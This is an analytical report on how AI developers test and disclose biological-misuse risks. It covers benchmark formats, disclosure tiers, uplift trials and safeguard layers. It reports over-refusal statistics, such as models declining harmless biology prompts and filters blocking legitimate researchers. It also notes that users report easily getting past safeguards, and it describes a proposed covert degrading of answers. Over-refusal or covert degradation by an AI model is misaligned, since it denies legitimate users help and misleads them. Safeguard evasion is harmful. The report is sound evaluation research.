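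Governments have since begun to write their own guidance. NIST drafted a document on good practice in automated benchmark tests of language models and took public comments until 31 March 2026. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state the purpose of a test and document its metrics, data and procedure. Both documents cover AI testing in general, whereas STREAM was written for chemical and biological tests.

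### How a test format hid progress

In its o3 report, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the same as its earlier model o1. A reader would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio later recommended a harder version, in which the model gets credit only if it selects every correct answer and no wrong ones. When SecureBio ran the harder version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

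The formats can produce such different results because a model can often pick the single right answer with incomplete knowledge. On a question with four options, random guessing finds the one right answer a quarter of the time, but it correctly marks every option as right or wrong only one time in 16. A model that judges three options correctly and the fourth incorrectly may still do well when it has to pick one answer, but it fails when it has to mark all four. Two models can therefore get the same score on the single-answer format even though one has considerably more knowledge.

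Reed and colleagues think that scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. But the format may not explain the whole difference, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, and OpenAI and SecureBio each ran their own tests.

OpenAI named the format in its report but didn't explain how the choice might affect the scores, and few readers would have worked that out for themselves. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, though, and OpenAI clearly explained in the same report its change of ProtocolQA from multiple-choice to open-ended questions. A similar sentence about the virology test would have warned readers not to treat two equal scores as evidence of no progress.

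### A report from September 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is considerably better on several of these points. OpenAI says it is concerned about novices who want to create known severe threats, and thinks their main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and unwritten knowledge. It ran four benchmarks on these skills, three of which are in the table.

| Test | Questions | Score that OpenAI treats as a warning sign | Astra's score | Astra's score if refusals count as correct |
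|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322, with every correct statement required | 31%, an estimate of what the 80th-percentile expert would score, from a study of 36 | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 108, open-ended | 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with PhDs | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60, multiple-choice | 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers | 63.33% | 90.00% |

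OpenAI now uses the harder version of the virology test and explains how it awards credit. This allows a fair comparison with human experts, who averaged 22.1% on the same version. Against that average, o3's old score of 59% would have looked nearly three times as high, but its score on the harder version was 44%, about twice the experts' average. When a developer doesn't explain the test format, readers may overestimate a model's lead over people or miss its improvement over earlier models.

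The column on refusals may be the most useful part. Astra declined to fully answer many questions about tacit knowledge. Its raw score is well below the 80% warning level, but counting every refusal as a correct answer puts it above that level. OpenAI uses the higher figure because it wants an upper limit on what the model can do. The true figure could be anywhere between the two, so readers who saw only the raw score could have mistaken refusals for a lack of skill.

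OpenAI also publishes its warning levels for each test. In 2025, Reed and colleagues noted that the company set such levels in advance for internal use and urged it to share more of them. OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded three of the four levels, and it therefore treats the model as High, its threshold for meaningful help to novices. But its summary doesn't include a rule for combining the tests, so a reader can't tell whether exceeding only two would have changed the decision. The company adds that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change its conclusion, without specifying what result would do so.

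OpenAI also describes the questions in its entries for the virology test and ProtocolQA without printing an example from either. In the ProtocolQA entry, it doesn't state who or what graded the open-ended answers, or how long the 19 scientists had to complete the test. It says in general terms that it tried "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". Scaffolding is software that helps a model plan its work and use tools. To earn even half a point under STREAM, a developer has to list the methods it used for each test.

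### Three levels of disclosure

Developers have to decide who should see the details they keep out of a public report. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts information from biological tests into three tiers. An asterisk in the table marks items that may move to a different tier depending on the result.

| Tier | Who sees the information | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
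| Public disclosure | Anyone | The research question and field of biology; an outline of the methods; full methods and results for public benchmarks; the background of human participants; the models tested*; example tasks*; how the testers analysed the results*; the main findings*; the study's limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers, important suppliers and third parties that help organise the exchange | Fully specified threat models*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation*; a general account of how the testers enhanced the model* |
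| Private disclosure | The developer and, where they need it, evaluators or government agencies | Specific weaknesses in a model*; details of training data; private datasets |

Suppose a developer tests whether a model can help a novice grow a virus. The developer could tell the public that it ran a test of virology troubleshooting, who took part and how the model scored. It might tell a government institute and a few researchers the exact virus and the steps it was worried about. If a particular phrasing of a request made the model give dangerous instructions, hardly anyone outside the company should know it until the developer had fixed the problem. The Forum suggests that developers could share such a weakness more widely after the fix, or after a set period such as 12 months.

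The Forum's general rule is to share information more widely only if there is high confidence that doing so won't create an information or attention hazard. Its members also have a commercial reason to favor this cautious rule, since training data and private test sets are valuable as well as sensitive. The brief gives both reasons for keeping them private. An outsider who learns only that a developer has withheld something can't tell which reason applied.

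### When the result changes the tier

Whether a piece of information is safe to publish can depend on the test result. The simplest example is the model's name. Normally a developer should publish it so that other researchers can interpret the result and perhaps repeat the test. But if the test revealed a weakness that attackers could exploit, they would learn from the name which model to target.

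The Frontier Model Forum's guidance isn't entirely consistent on whether to name the model. In one passage, the Forum favours naming a model that is already public, because outside security experts could then help reduce the risk. In another, it recommends withholding the name if the weakness could significantly increase biological risk. A developer that found such a weakness in a public model could defend either choice.

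The Forum accepts that researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk if a test shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold. But if developers publish full details after reassuring results and almost nothing after worrying ones, the public record will make the results of biological testing look more reassuring than they are. Careful readers may also start to treat a thin report as bad news, which would defeat part of the purpose of withholding the details.

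Some experts want developers to disclose more when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. They argue that if the model can't help with a particular task, describing the test should give an attacker little to exploit. They also argue that outsiders have a strong interest in checking the claim, because the developer is asking people to accept the model as safe based on it.

The second reason seems stronger than the first, which assumes that the developer's conclusion is correct. If the testers used poor prompts and missed a capability, a detailed report could point attackers towards it. But this risk is also an argument for letting more people check the elicitation, since they might find the mistake before an attacker does.

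OpenAI and Anthropic already treat their leading models as able to help novices, so their remaining claims of inability mostly concern expert teams and novel weapons. Outsiders most need to examine these claims, but they involve the most severe threats, and the Forum wants developers to keep full threat models for those mostly private, even within trusted networks. A reader may therefore learn that a model can't do a rare specialist's work without learning exactly what work the developer meant.

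### Where STREAM and the tiers conflict

The two schemes agree on many points. Both call for developers to publish human baselines and the limitations of their tests. They also call for an example question with the dangerous parts removed, though none of the three reports from spring 2025 included one.

STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum differ most clearly over elicitation. STREAM gives full credit only if a developer publishes a detailed account of its methods, including how it designed its prompts, what data it used for any extra training, and how much computing it allowed. The Forum puts even a high-level account of such methods in the middle tier by default. It would let a developer tell the public roughly how many hours its testers spent or that they gave the model tools, and keep further detail for trusted contacts. The Forum acknowledges that many experts favour public disclosure,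 but found too little agreement to recommend it.

Readers need a good description of elicitation to judge whether a low score means anything, because better prompts and tools can change a model's score a lot. But the same description could help an attacker get more out of the model. The risk probably varies by method. Publishing the number of attempts per question would teach an attacker almost nothing, while a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards should stay private. Developers could therefore publish much more than they do without releasing the sensitive parts.

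STREAM and the Forum disagree less sharply over threat models and the interpretation of results. At minimum, STREAM requires a description of the type of attacker, the route to harm and the capability of concern, which a developer can usually give without naming a pathogen. The Forum would share fully specified threat models only within trusted networks. On interpretation, STREAM would have developers publish how each test affected the conclusion and what the staff disagreed about, while the Forum would have them publish the main findings and share the detailed reasoning more narrowly.

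### Attestation

An attestation is a statement by an outside party that it has seen and checked details the developer withheld from the public. McCaslin and colleagues use attestations to settle most of the conflict with the tiers. Under STREAM, a developer can omit sensitive details without losing credit if it confirms in its report that it gave those details to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party provides an attestation about them.

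For elicitation, the developer could publish a general description of its methods and give the full prompts, settings and records to an evaluator. The evaluator would check whether the testers followed good practice and publish its view. Readers would then know that someone competent had looked at the prompts, without the prompts being made public.

How much readers learn from an evaluator's attestation depends on its wording. "We have seen the details" is almost worthless, since an evaluator could write it about a terrible test. In a useful attestation, the evaluator would state what it saw, whether it found the work adequate, and what it couldn't check. UK AISI did something similar in the report on Astra, though its subject was whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning, not biology. It noted that it had limited time and hadn't completed its tests of the model carrying out longer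 tasks on its own.

The outside party also has to be free to reach and publish a conclusion the developer doesn't like. METR (2026) did so after reviewing the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI research and development. Even with additional non-public material from Anthropic, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. It also criticised the small sample and the framing of questions in a survey Anthropic had relied on. A reviewer doesn't have this freedom if the developer can edit the review, so SecureBio keeps control of its public write-ups and lets developers ask only for the removal of confidential business information.

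## What capability tests and uplift studies can show

A biological test may not show how much a model would help someone make a weapon, even if the developer reports it in full and an outsider confirms every detail. What it shows depends partly on the kind of test. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (August 2026) distinguishes three kinds, none of which measures biological risk directly. A capability evaluation measures how well a model performs set tasks. A safeguard evaluation tests whether controls prevent or limit harmful help in a particular configuration. An uplift study compares how well people perform with and without a model.

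NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit that also works on biological threats. It runs the working group with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the group's members come from organisations that evaluate models in China, the European Union, Britain and the United States. These evaluators have developed their methods with little contact with each other, so their findings on the same model can seem to conflict. The cause can be as trivial as one team setting the model's reasoning effort to "high" and another setting it to "max", without either reporting it.

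The group plans to produce a common reporting template and an exercise in which members use the same finding to make decisions about safeguards and release. The exercise should show whether members disagree about the evidence, the threat model, or how much risk to accept. The group won't test or certify models itself, and its members may discuss only public information, so it can't settle disputes over a developer's private tests.

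### From a score to a claim about risk

If a model answers half the questions correctly on a hard test of virology troubleshooting, several other things must also be true before it follows that a biological attack has become more likely.

A capability test has to measure a skill that an attacker would need. ProtocolQA, for example, tests models on errors that its designers inserted into published protocols. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. A high score may therefore reflect a skill that is less useful to an attacker than it seems.

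The skill also has to remove a bottleneck, a step that would otherwise have stopped the attacker. NTI considers a model's ability to diagnose failed experiments or use scientific tools stronger evidence than textbook knowledge, provided it lets someone complete a step they otherwise couldn't.

Finally, there has to be a plausible person who wants to do harm, can carry out the remaining steps and has access to the model in the form the evaluators tested.

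A high score can't establish a danger by itself, because any of these conditions might fail. A low score can sometimes rule one out, because an attack that depends on the model's help with a step will fail if the model can't provide it. This holds only if the test is sensitive enough that a model with the skill would almost certainly do well, and the testers have elicited the model's full ability.

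Some invented figures show why failing a test can be stronger evidence than passing it. Suppose 95% of models that could really help a novice would pass a certain written test, but so would 70% of models that couldn't. Someone who initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 50% should raise it only to 58% if the model passes (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.70)), but lower it to 14% if the model fails (0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.30)). Now suppose the testers used weak prompts, so that 40% of the dangerous models and 50% of the harmless ones fail. A failure then lowers the estimate only to 44%, so it provides little evidence that the model is safe.

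Written tests were therefore more useful when models were bad enough to fail them.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known of these tests is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT. The original version has 322 questions, many with images, on practical laboratory work such as isolating viruses, growing tissue cultures and working out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, and left out openly hazardous material. The questions are meant to be impossible to answer by searching the web.

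SecureBio's recommended format gives four to ten statements per question and no partial credit. Virologists averaged 22.1% in this format on questions in their own areas of expertise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet, but couldn't ask a language model or a colleague. A virologist with a failed experiment would normally have days to think about it, colleagues to consult and the cells to look at. The baseline shows that the questions are hard, but a model that beats it has outperformed experts only at answering timed written questions, which is a small part of their job.

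Models had passed this baseline by early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of the virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). The table gives some later scores, including two from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the company published in November with its first open-weight model.

| Version of the test | Who or what took it | Score | Who ran the model |
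|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 322 questions | Human experts | 22.1% | – |
| Original | GPT-5.5 (pre-release) | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Original | GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio |
| Original | GPT-6 Astra | 55.78% | OpenAI |
| Revised, 107 text-only questions | Human experts | 21.1% | – |
| Revised, text-only | Beam | 52% | Reflection AI |
| Revised, text-only | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% | Reflection AI |

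The two groups of scores are not comparable, because SecureBio revised the test in July 2026 and Reflection AI used only the questions without images, 107 of the revised test's 279. The table therefore doesn't show that GLM-5.2 is better at virology than Astra. But both open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored about two and a half times as high as experts on the same questions.

Reflection AI notes that the test doesn't directly assess whether a model would give harmful help, whether anyone could carry out the work successfully, or how much the model would improve a user's performance in the laboratory. Developers don't always state such limits when they report a high score.

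### Saturation and contamination

A benchmark is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. This often happens as scores approach 100%, but it can happen at much lower scores. Reflection AI also ran 13 open-weight models on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has 100 questions about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider especially worrying. All 13 exceeded the human reference score of 31%, and the lowest scored 48.3%. The top five were within one percentage point of each other, or one question. A developer that uses expert performance as its warning level can no longer use this test to decide which models need stronger safeguards.

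SecureBio now publishes its scores on a public dashboard, partly to detect saturation. Evaluators have also written harder tests, such as World-Class Biology, which has 96 free-answer questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Biologists with PhDs averaged below 14% on it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, while Reflection AI reported 37.9% for Beam. The models probably differ in ability, but the answers might also have been marked differently. Reflection AI used a jury of three other AI models to grade the answers, and a stricter or more lenient jury would have changed the gap.

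Other new tests give the model a task rather than a question. In one by SecureBio, the model has to rebuild a published biological AI tool from the paper that describes it. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Tests like this are closer to real research and leave more room for models to improve, but they still take place entirely on a computer.

A test can also be contaminated, which means that its questions or answers have ended up in a model's training data, so the model can repeat a memorized answer instead of working it out. A few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found complete questions from two public benchmarks online, and a company that collects training data from the web could easily pick up the same pages. Contamination makes a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, than it is. Keeping the questions private helps, but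 it also prevents outsiders from checking their quality.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies in 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The scores in its review are out of date, but most of its criticisms still apply. It found that most publicly described benchmarks were already saturated, and that companies described many of their other tests too vaguely to interpret. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people using only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set the warning level at five times that baseline, or 125%, but didn't explain what the highest possible score was.

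Epoch AI also thought that the tests didn't answer the strongest sceptics, who stress manual skill or the difficulty of equipping a virology laboratory without attracting attention. Multiple-choice questions barely address either. But Epoch AI didn't entirely accept these objections, noting that expert virologists don't seem to treat manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to a laboratory.

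It concluded that existing tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But it also concluded that Anthropic was largely right to tighten its safeguards, because the tests could no longer rule out this danger.

### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers try to find a system's dangerous behaviour before an attacker does. In biology, they are usually specialists who talk freely with a model and judge its answers. They can follow up on a surprising answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions, and they can ask about work that isn't in any training data. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, one of its experts gave the model a set of samples and a research aim. The model proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished follow-up study.

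Evidence of this kind is useful for the expert threat model because it shows what a skilled person can do with an AI model, but it is less informative about novices. A virologist knows which question to ask next and spots a wrong answer, whereas a beginner might spend a week following it. The results also depend on who does the testing and for how long. SecureBio's three experts spent about 22 hours in total with GPT-5.5, and there was no comparison group working without it. Finding no dangerous answers in that time would be weak evidence of safety, although finding one would be real evidence of danger.

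### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

An uplift study can test whether people achieve more with a model than without one, which the written tests do not measure. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such study in a physical biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and funders advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

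The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no safety classifiers running. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models, then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

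They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus often used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, so participants had to work out the methods and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

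The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered before the trial began, was completion of the three core tasks of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result was compatible with models cutting the rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

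Results on the individual tasks were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates were 79.7% with models and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. That comparison should be treated with some caution, because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less alike. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, more people completed the step with models than without in 21 cases.

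DNA assembly went worse. Participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and reagents, and the models often suggested incorrect ones. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading a description. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph to a model. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture.

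Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), and they put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%.

This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but it requires assumptions that the main result doesn't. The researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data, and it lets results from one task influence the estimates for the others. For the core sequence, it gives a ratio of 1.32 even though slightly fewer people finished with models than without them. Combining tasks this way is reasonable if models help in much the same way across them, but misleading if models help with cell culture and not with DNA assembly, as the participants'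 experience suggests.

### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues published a very different result the same month. They also studied novices, but gave them biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a science background answered questions from several benchmarks, alternating between access to models and only the internet. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one longer task each under one of the two conditions.

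Novices with AI models did far better than novices without them, scoring 27.7% compared with 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Experts scored 22.2%. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but lower on a test of molecular biology.

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate overall. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the percentage of correct answers. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. This is still a large effect, and even the lower end of the odds ratio's confidence interval, 2.63, would be a substantial gain.

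The study's written results come from only ten people, participants knew which condition they were in, and the researchers couldn't completely rule out the use of models outside the study's platform. None of these weaknesses seems likely to fully explain such a large gap.

Both studies used much the same generation of models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the models don't explain why the results differ. The most likely explanation is that participants in one study answered written questions, while those in the other did laboratory work. Someone answering a written question can succeed by copying a correct answer from a model. Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the answers worse. A participant in a laboratory who gets a correct answer still has to recognise it as correct, find the right materials,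 keep the cells free of contamination for days and notice when something has gone wrong.

One of the computer tasks, a long virology problem, also supports this explanation. The researchers gave everyone the scientific paper that described the key method. Novices with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The models may have been most useful for finding and summarising knowledge, which would explain why the advantage disappeared once everyone had the right paper. This result is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions to the human participants.

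The studies also differ in how easily they could detect an effect. Zhang and colleagues collected many answers from each of the ten people, whereas the main laboratory result was a single yes or no for each participant, and almost all of these were no.

### What the laboratory trial could have detected

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to complete the core tasks, but the tasks were much harder than expected. Using the success rate they observed without models, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

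The author's own calculation expresses this as a completion rate. It uses a standard approximation that converts each proportion *p* to 2 × arcsin(√*p*), so that a gap of a given size is about equally easy to detect whether success is rare or common. For a two-sided test at the usual 5% level with 80% power, and *n* people in each group, the gap between the converted proportions has to be at least:

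(1.96 + 0.84) ÷ √(*n* ÷ 2)

Models would have had to at least triple the completion rate for the trial to have a good chance of detecting the effect. With 76 people per group, the required gap is 2.80 ÷ 6.16, or 0.45. The 6.6% completion rate without models converts to 0.52, so the rate with models has to convert to at least 0.97, or about 22%. Roughly 17 of the 77 people with models would have had to finish, rather than the 4 who did. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement and lowers the required rate to about 20%.

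The null result is therefore evidence against a very large effect. If models had improved the odds of finishing the core tasks as much as they improved the odds of a correct answer in the computer study, about 23% of people with models would have finished, and the trial would probably have detected the difference. So mid-2025 models probably didn't help novices nearly as much in this laboratory as they did on written tests.

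The trial provides much less evidence about smaller effects, such as a doubling of the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, which would still worry most biosecurity officials. By the same approximation, a trial would need about 310 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that there was no uplift.

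Even a larger trial of the same design would have left some questions open. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so they didn't test whether a model could help someone obtain them. Participants did the steps separately rather than as one project. A determined attacker might also work for much longer than eight weeks and learn to use the models better. But an attacker without a ready-made laboratory might never get as far as these participants. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can judge a model's advice and already have the manual skills that novices lacked, or about later models, which score higher on the written tests.

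Estimating risk from an uplift trial requires judgement, even if the trial clearly finds uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely an outbreak caused by people would be if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood. Developers and governments have to make a similar judgement whenever they use a trial like this to decide on safeguards.

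## How safeguards against biological misuse are judged

OpenAI and Anthropic treat their leading models as able to help novices make known biological weapons, but still release these models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that safety frameworks allow such releases but require extra protections. Because the developer can no longer argue that its model is unable to help an attacker, it argues that the model will not help people who would misuse it.

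A claim that safeguards work is harder to check than a claim about what a model can do. An evaluator can test a capability with little more than the model and some good questions. Whether safeguards work also depends on who is asking, how hard they try, and what the company does after the first suspicious request. Their effectiveness can also change quickly, because a company can adjust a filter without changing the model.

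Nobody has settled how to judge safeguards against biological misuse, as GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out. Officials have already faced this problem with cyberattacks. When Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, some people feared that users could bypass its safeguards and reach its offensive cyber capabilities. Government officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

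### The layers, and what an outsider can see of them

Developers combine several safeguards. The table describes the main ones in plain words, with what an evaluator could realistically observe of each.

| Layer | What the developer does | What an evaluator can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes detailed material on dangerous pathogens and weapons before training | Whether the finished model lacks the knowledge, but not what the developer removed, unless it shares its records |
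| Trained refusals | Trains the model to decline dangerous requests | How often the model refuses test requests, provided the developer switches off the filters around it |
| Input and output filters | Runs separate programs that scan requests and answers | How many dangerous requests get through, and how many harmless ones the filters block |
| Account checks | Verifies users' identities, or reserves some abilities for approved users | The written rules and how they treat a test account, but rarely how many real impostors succeed |
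| Monitoring | Looks for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time and acts on them | Very little without the company's records or a planned exercise |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes weaknesses in every layer of safeguards. Developers can't easily remove dangerous training data without losing useful knowledge, and a model may still infer the removed information from harmless material. Trained refusals change a model's behaviour but leave its knowledge in place. Identity checks raise privacy concerns and may exclude legitimate users. Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single message would, but it is hard to define suspicious patterns without also flagging ordinary research.

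The Forum also lists experimental ideas, such as detecting a harmful user and slowing down or degrading the model's answers without the user realising that the company has intervened. This could badly mislead a legitimate scientist if the system mistakenly flagged them. It would also complicate testing, since an evaluator who didn't know about it might conclude that the model lacked the knowledge.

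Developers stack imperfect safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Suppose, for illustration, that trained refusals and a filter each stop 90% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, 1% of dangerous requests get past both, but if they fail on the same requests, 10% get through and the filter adds nothing. Testing each safeguard separately can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators also need to test them together.

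GovAI finds that most evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. Yet *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which discusses specialised biological models, calls access control the most consequential layer of safeguards because it determines whether a developer can enforce the others. Evaluators may concentrate on model refusals partly because they are easy to count.

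### Refusing the right requests

Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). To interpret this figure, a reader would need to know which requests Meta used. They would also need to know how many harmless questions the model refused, because a model that refused every question about biology would score 100%.

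*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake using 542 prompts written by 15 specialists with PhDs. Of the prompts, 249 concern the most dangerous subjects, which a model should refuse to discuss with general users. Another 149 concern dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. A model should refuse these prompts from the general public but could answer them for vetted scientists. The remaining 144 are harmless, though many come close to a dangerous subject, and a model should answer them for anyone.

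The researchers gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. Unless a company's filter had blocked the request, three other AI models voted on whether the answer contained what the user had asked for.

The models' rates of correct refusal ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, but it also answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, the lowest share of any model, while most models answered more than 98%. The strictest Claude models made most of their mistakes on prompts near the boundary between harmless and harmful, so their error rate on everyday biology questions would be much lower.

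Caution does seem to make models less useful, but not always to the same degree. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly refused 45.5% of the dangerous and dual-use prompts when the researchers first tested it in May 2026 and 73.5% when they repeated the test on 2 July. Its answers to harmless prompts hardly changed, so Google had apparently improved the safeguards without making the model noticeably less useful, at least on this test.

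Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on one of the most dangerous subjects, which the researchers did not name. Even the four models with the best refusal rates did badly on it. The overall scores don't show this gap, so a developer that publishes only an overall percentage could have the same gap without readers knowing.

BioTIER uses single, direct requests, so it measures whether a model answers them, not whether its safeguards would withstand a determined attacker. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that robustness to such attackers varied substantially between companies and between subjects, and that several frontier models missed its proposed minimum standard. Ordinary users may also get past safeguards without much effort. In the computer-based study of novices by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty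 in getting dual-use information despite the safeguards, though this was their own impression and concerned models from 2025.

### DualChem and the gap between recognising a risk and acting on it

DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISSI, tests how models respond to ambiguous requests. Many older benchmarks use openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem uses realistic questions that a chemist might ask for a good reason, on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis procedures. Experts compiled the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level training reviewed them. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject.

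The models that Scale tested were generally right about half the time. Their judgements of how serious a question was differed considerably from experts' judgements, and they usually answered even the questions they had recognised as dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but she found no such relationship.

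Answering a dual-use question isn't necessarily a failure, because most people who ask one have a legitimate reason. The lack of a relationship between risk and refusal is more worrying. It suggests that a model can label a question as dangerous without being more likely to refuse it, so a developer can't show that its safeguards work just by testing whether the model recognizes dangerous questions. The accuracy figure also matters, because a wrong answer may not help an attacker.

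Other researchers have found similar results. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a second set of chemistry tests, found that many models either refused a broad range of harmless chemistry requests or were permissive about controlled substances. In cybersecurity, *CyberDualEval* (2026) concluded that current models don't distinguish well enough between low-risk and high-risk requests. It scores each response by how much the response reduces the work still needed for misuse, which is more informative than counting refusals. A biological version would be valuable but awkward to build, because graders would need a description of the remaining work.

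### What false alarms cost

Safeguards have to find very few dangerous requests among a huge number of legitimate ones. In a hypothetical example, users send a model 10 million biology queries, 100 of them malicious. A filter detects 95% of the malicious queries and wrongly flags 0.5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Malicious queries | Legitimate queries |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | about 50,000 |
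| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,950,000 |

Only about one flag in 527 is correct, even though the filter misclassifies only a small percentage of queries. At five minutes per flag, checking them all would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work for one person. A filter with a tenth as many false alarms would still produce more than 50 of them for every malicious query it caught.

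A second, more careful check would help. Suppose it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. Staff would then have about 86 malicious queries and 500 legitimate ones to review, which is manageable. But the two checks together would miss about 14 of the 100 malicious queries, compared with 5 for the first filter alone. Developers can adjust this trade-off by changing how strict each check is, and better filters improve it, but false alarms will probably still outnumber true ones because real attackers are rare.

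If the filter blocks whatever it flags, 50,000 legitimate questions go unanswered. These won't be spread evenly among users: a schoolteacher may never notice the filter, while a virologist working on vaccines could run into it every day. An average false alarm rate of 0.5% would not show this, so developers should also report the rate for the scientists most likely to ask about pathogens. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI admits that its "standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers".

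### The case for trusted access

Trusted access programmes can reduce the number of false alarms. In the invented example, if researchers who could pass vetting sent 40,000 of the wrongly flagged queries, moving those researchers to a separate tier would leave about 10,000 false alarms among everyone else. The developer could then make the public filter stricter, since fewer of the remaining users would have a good reason to ask about dangerous work.

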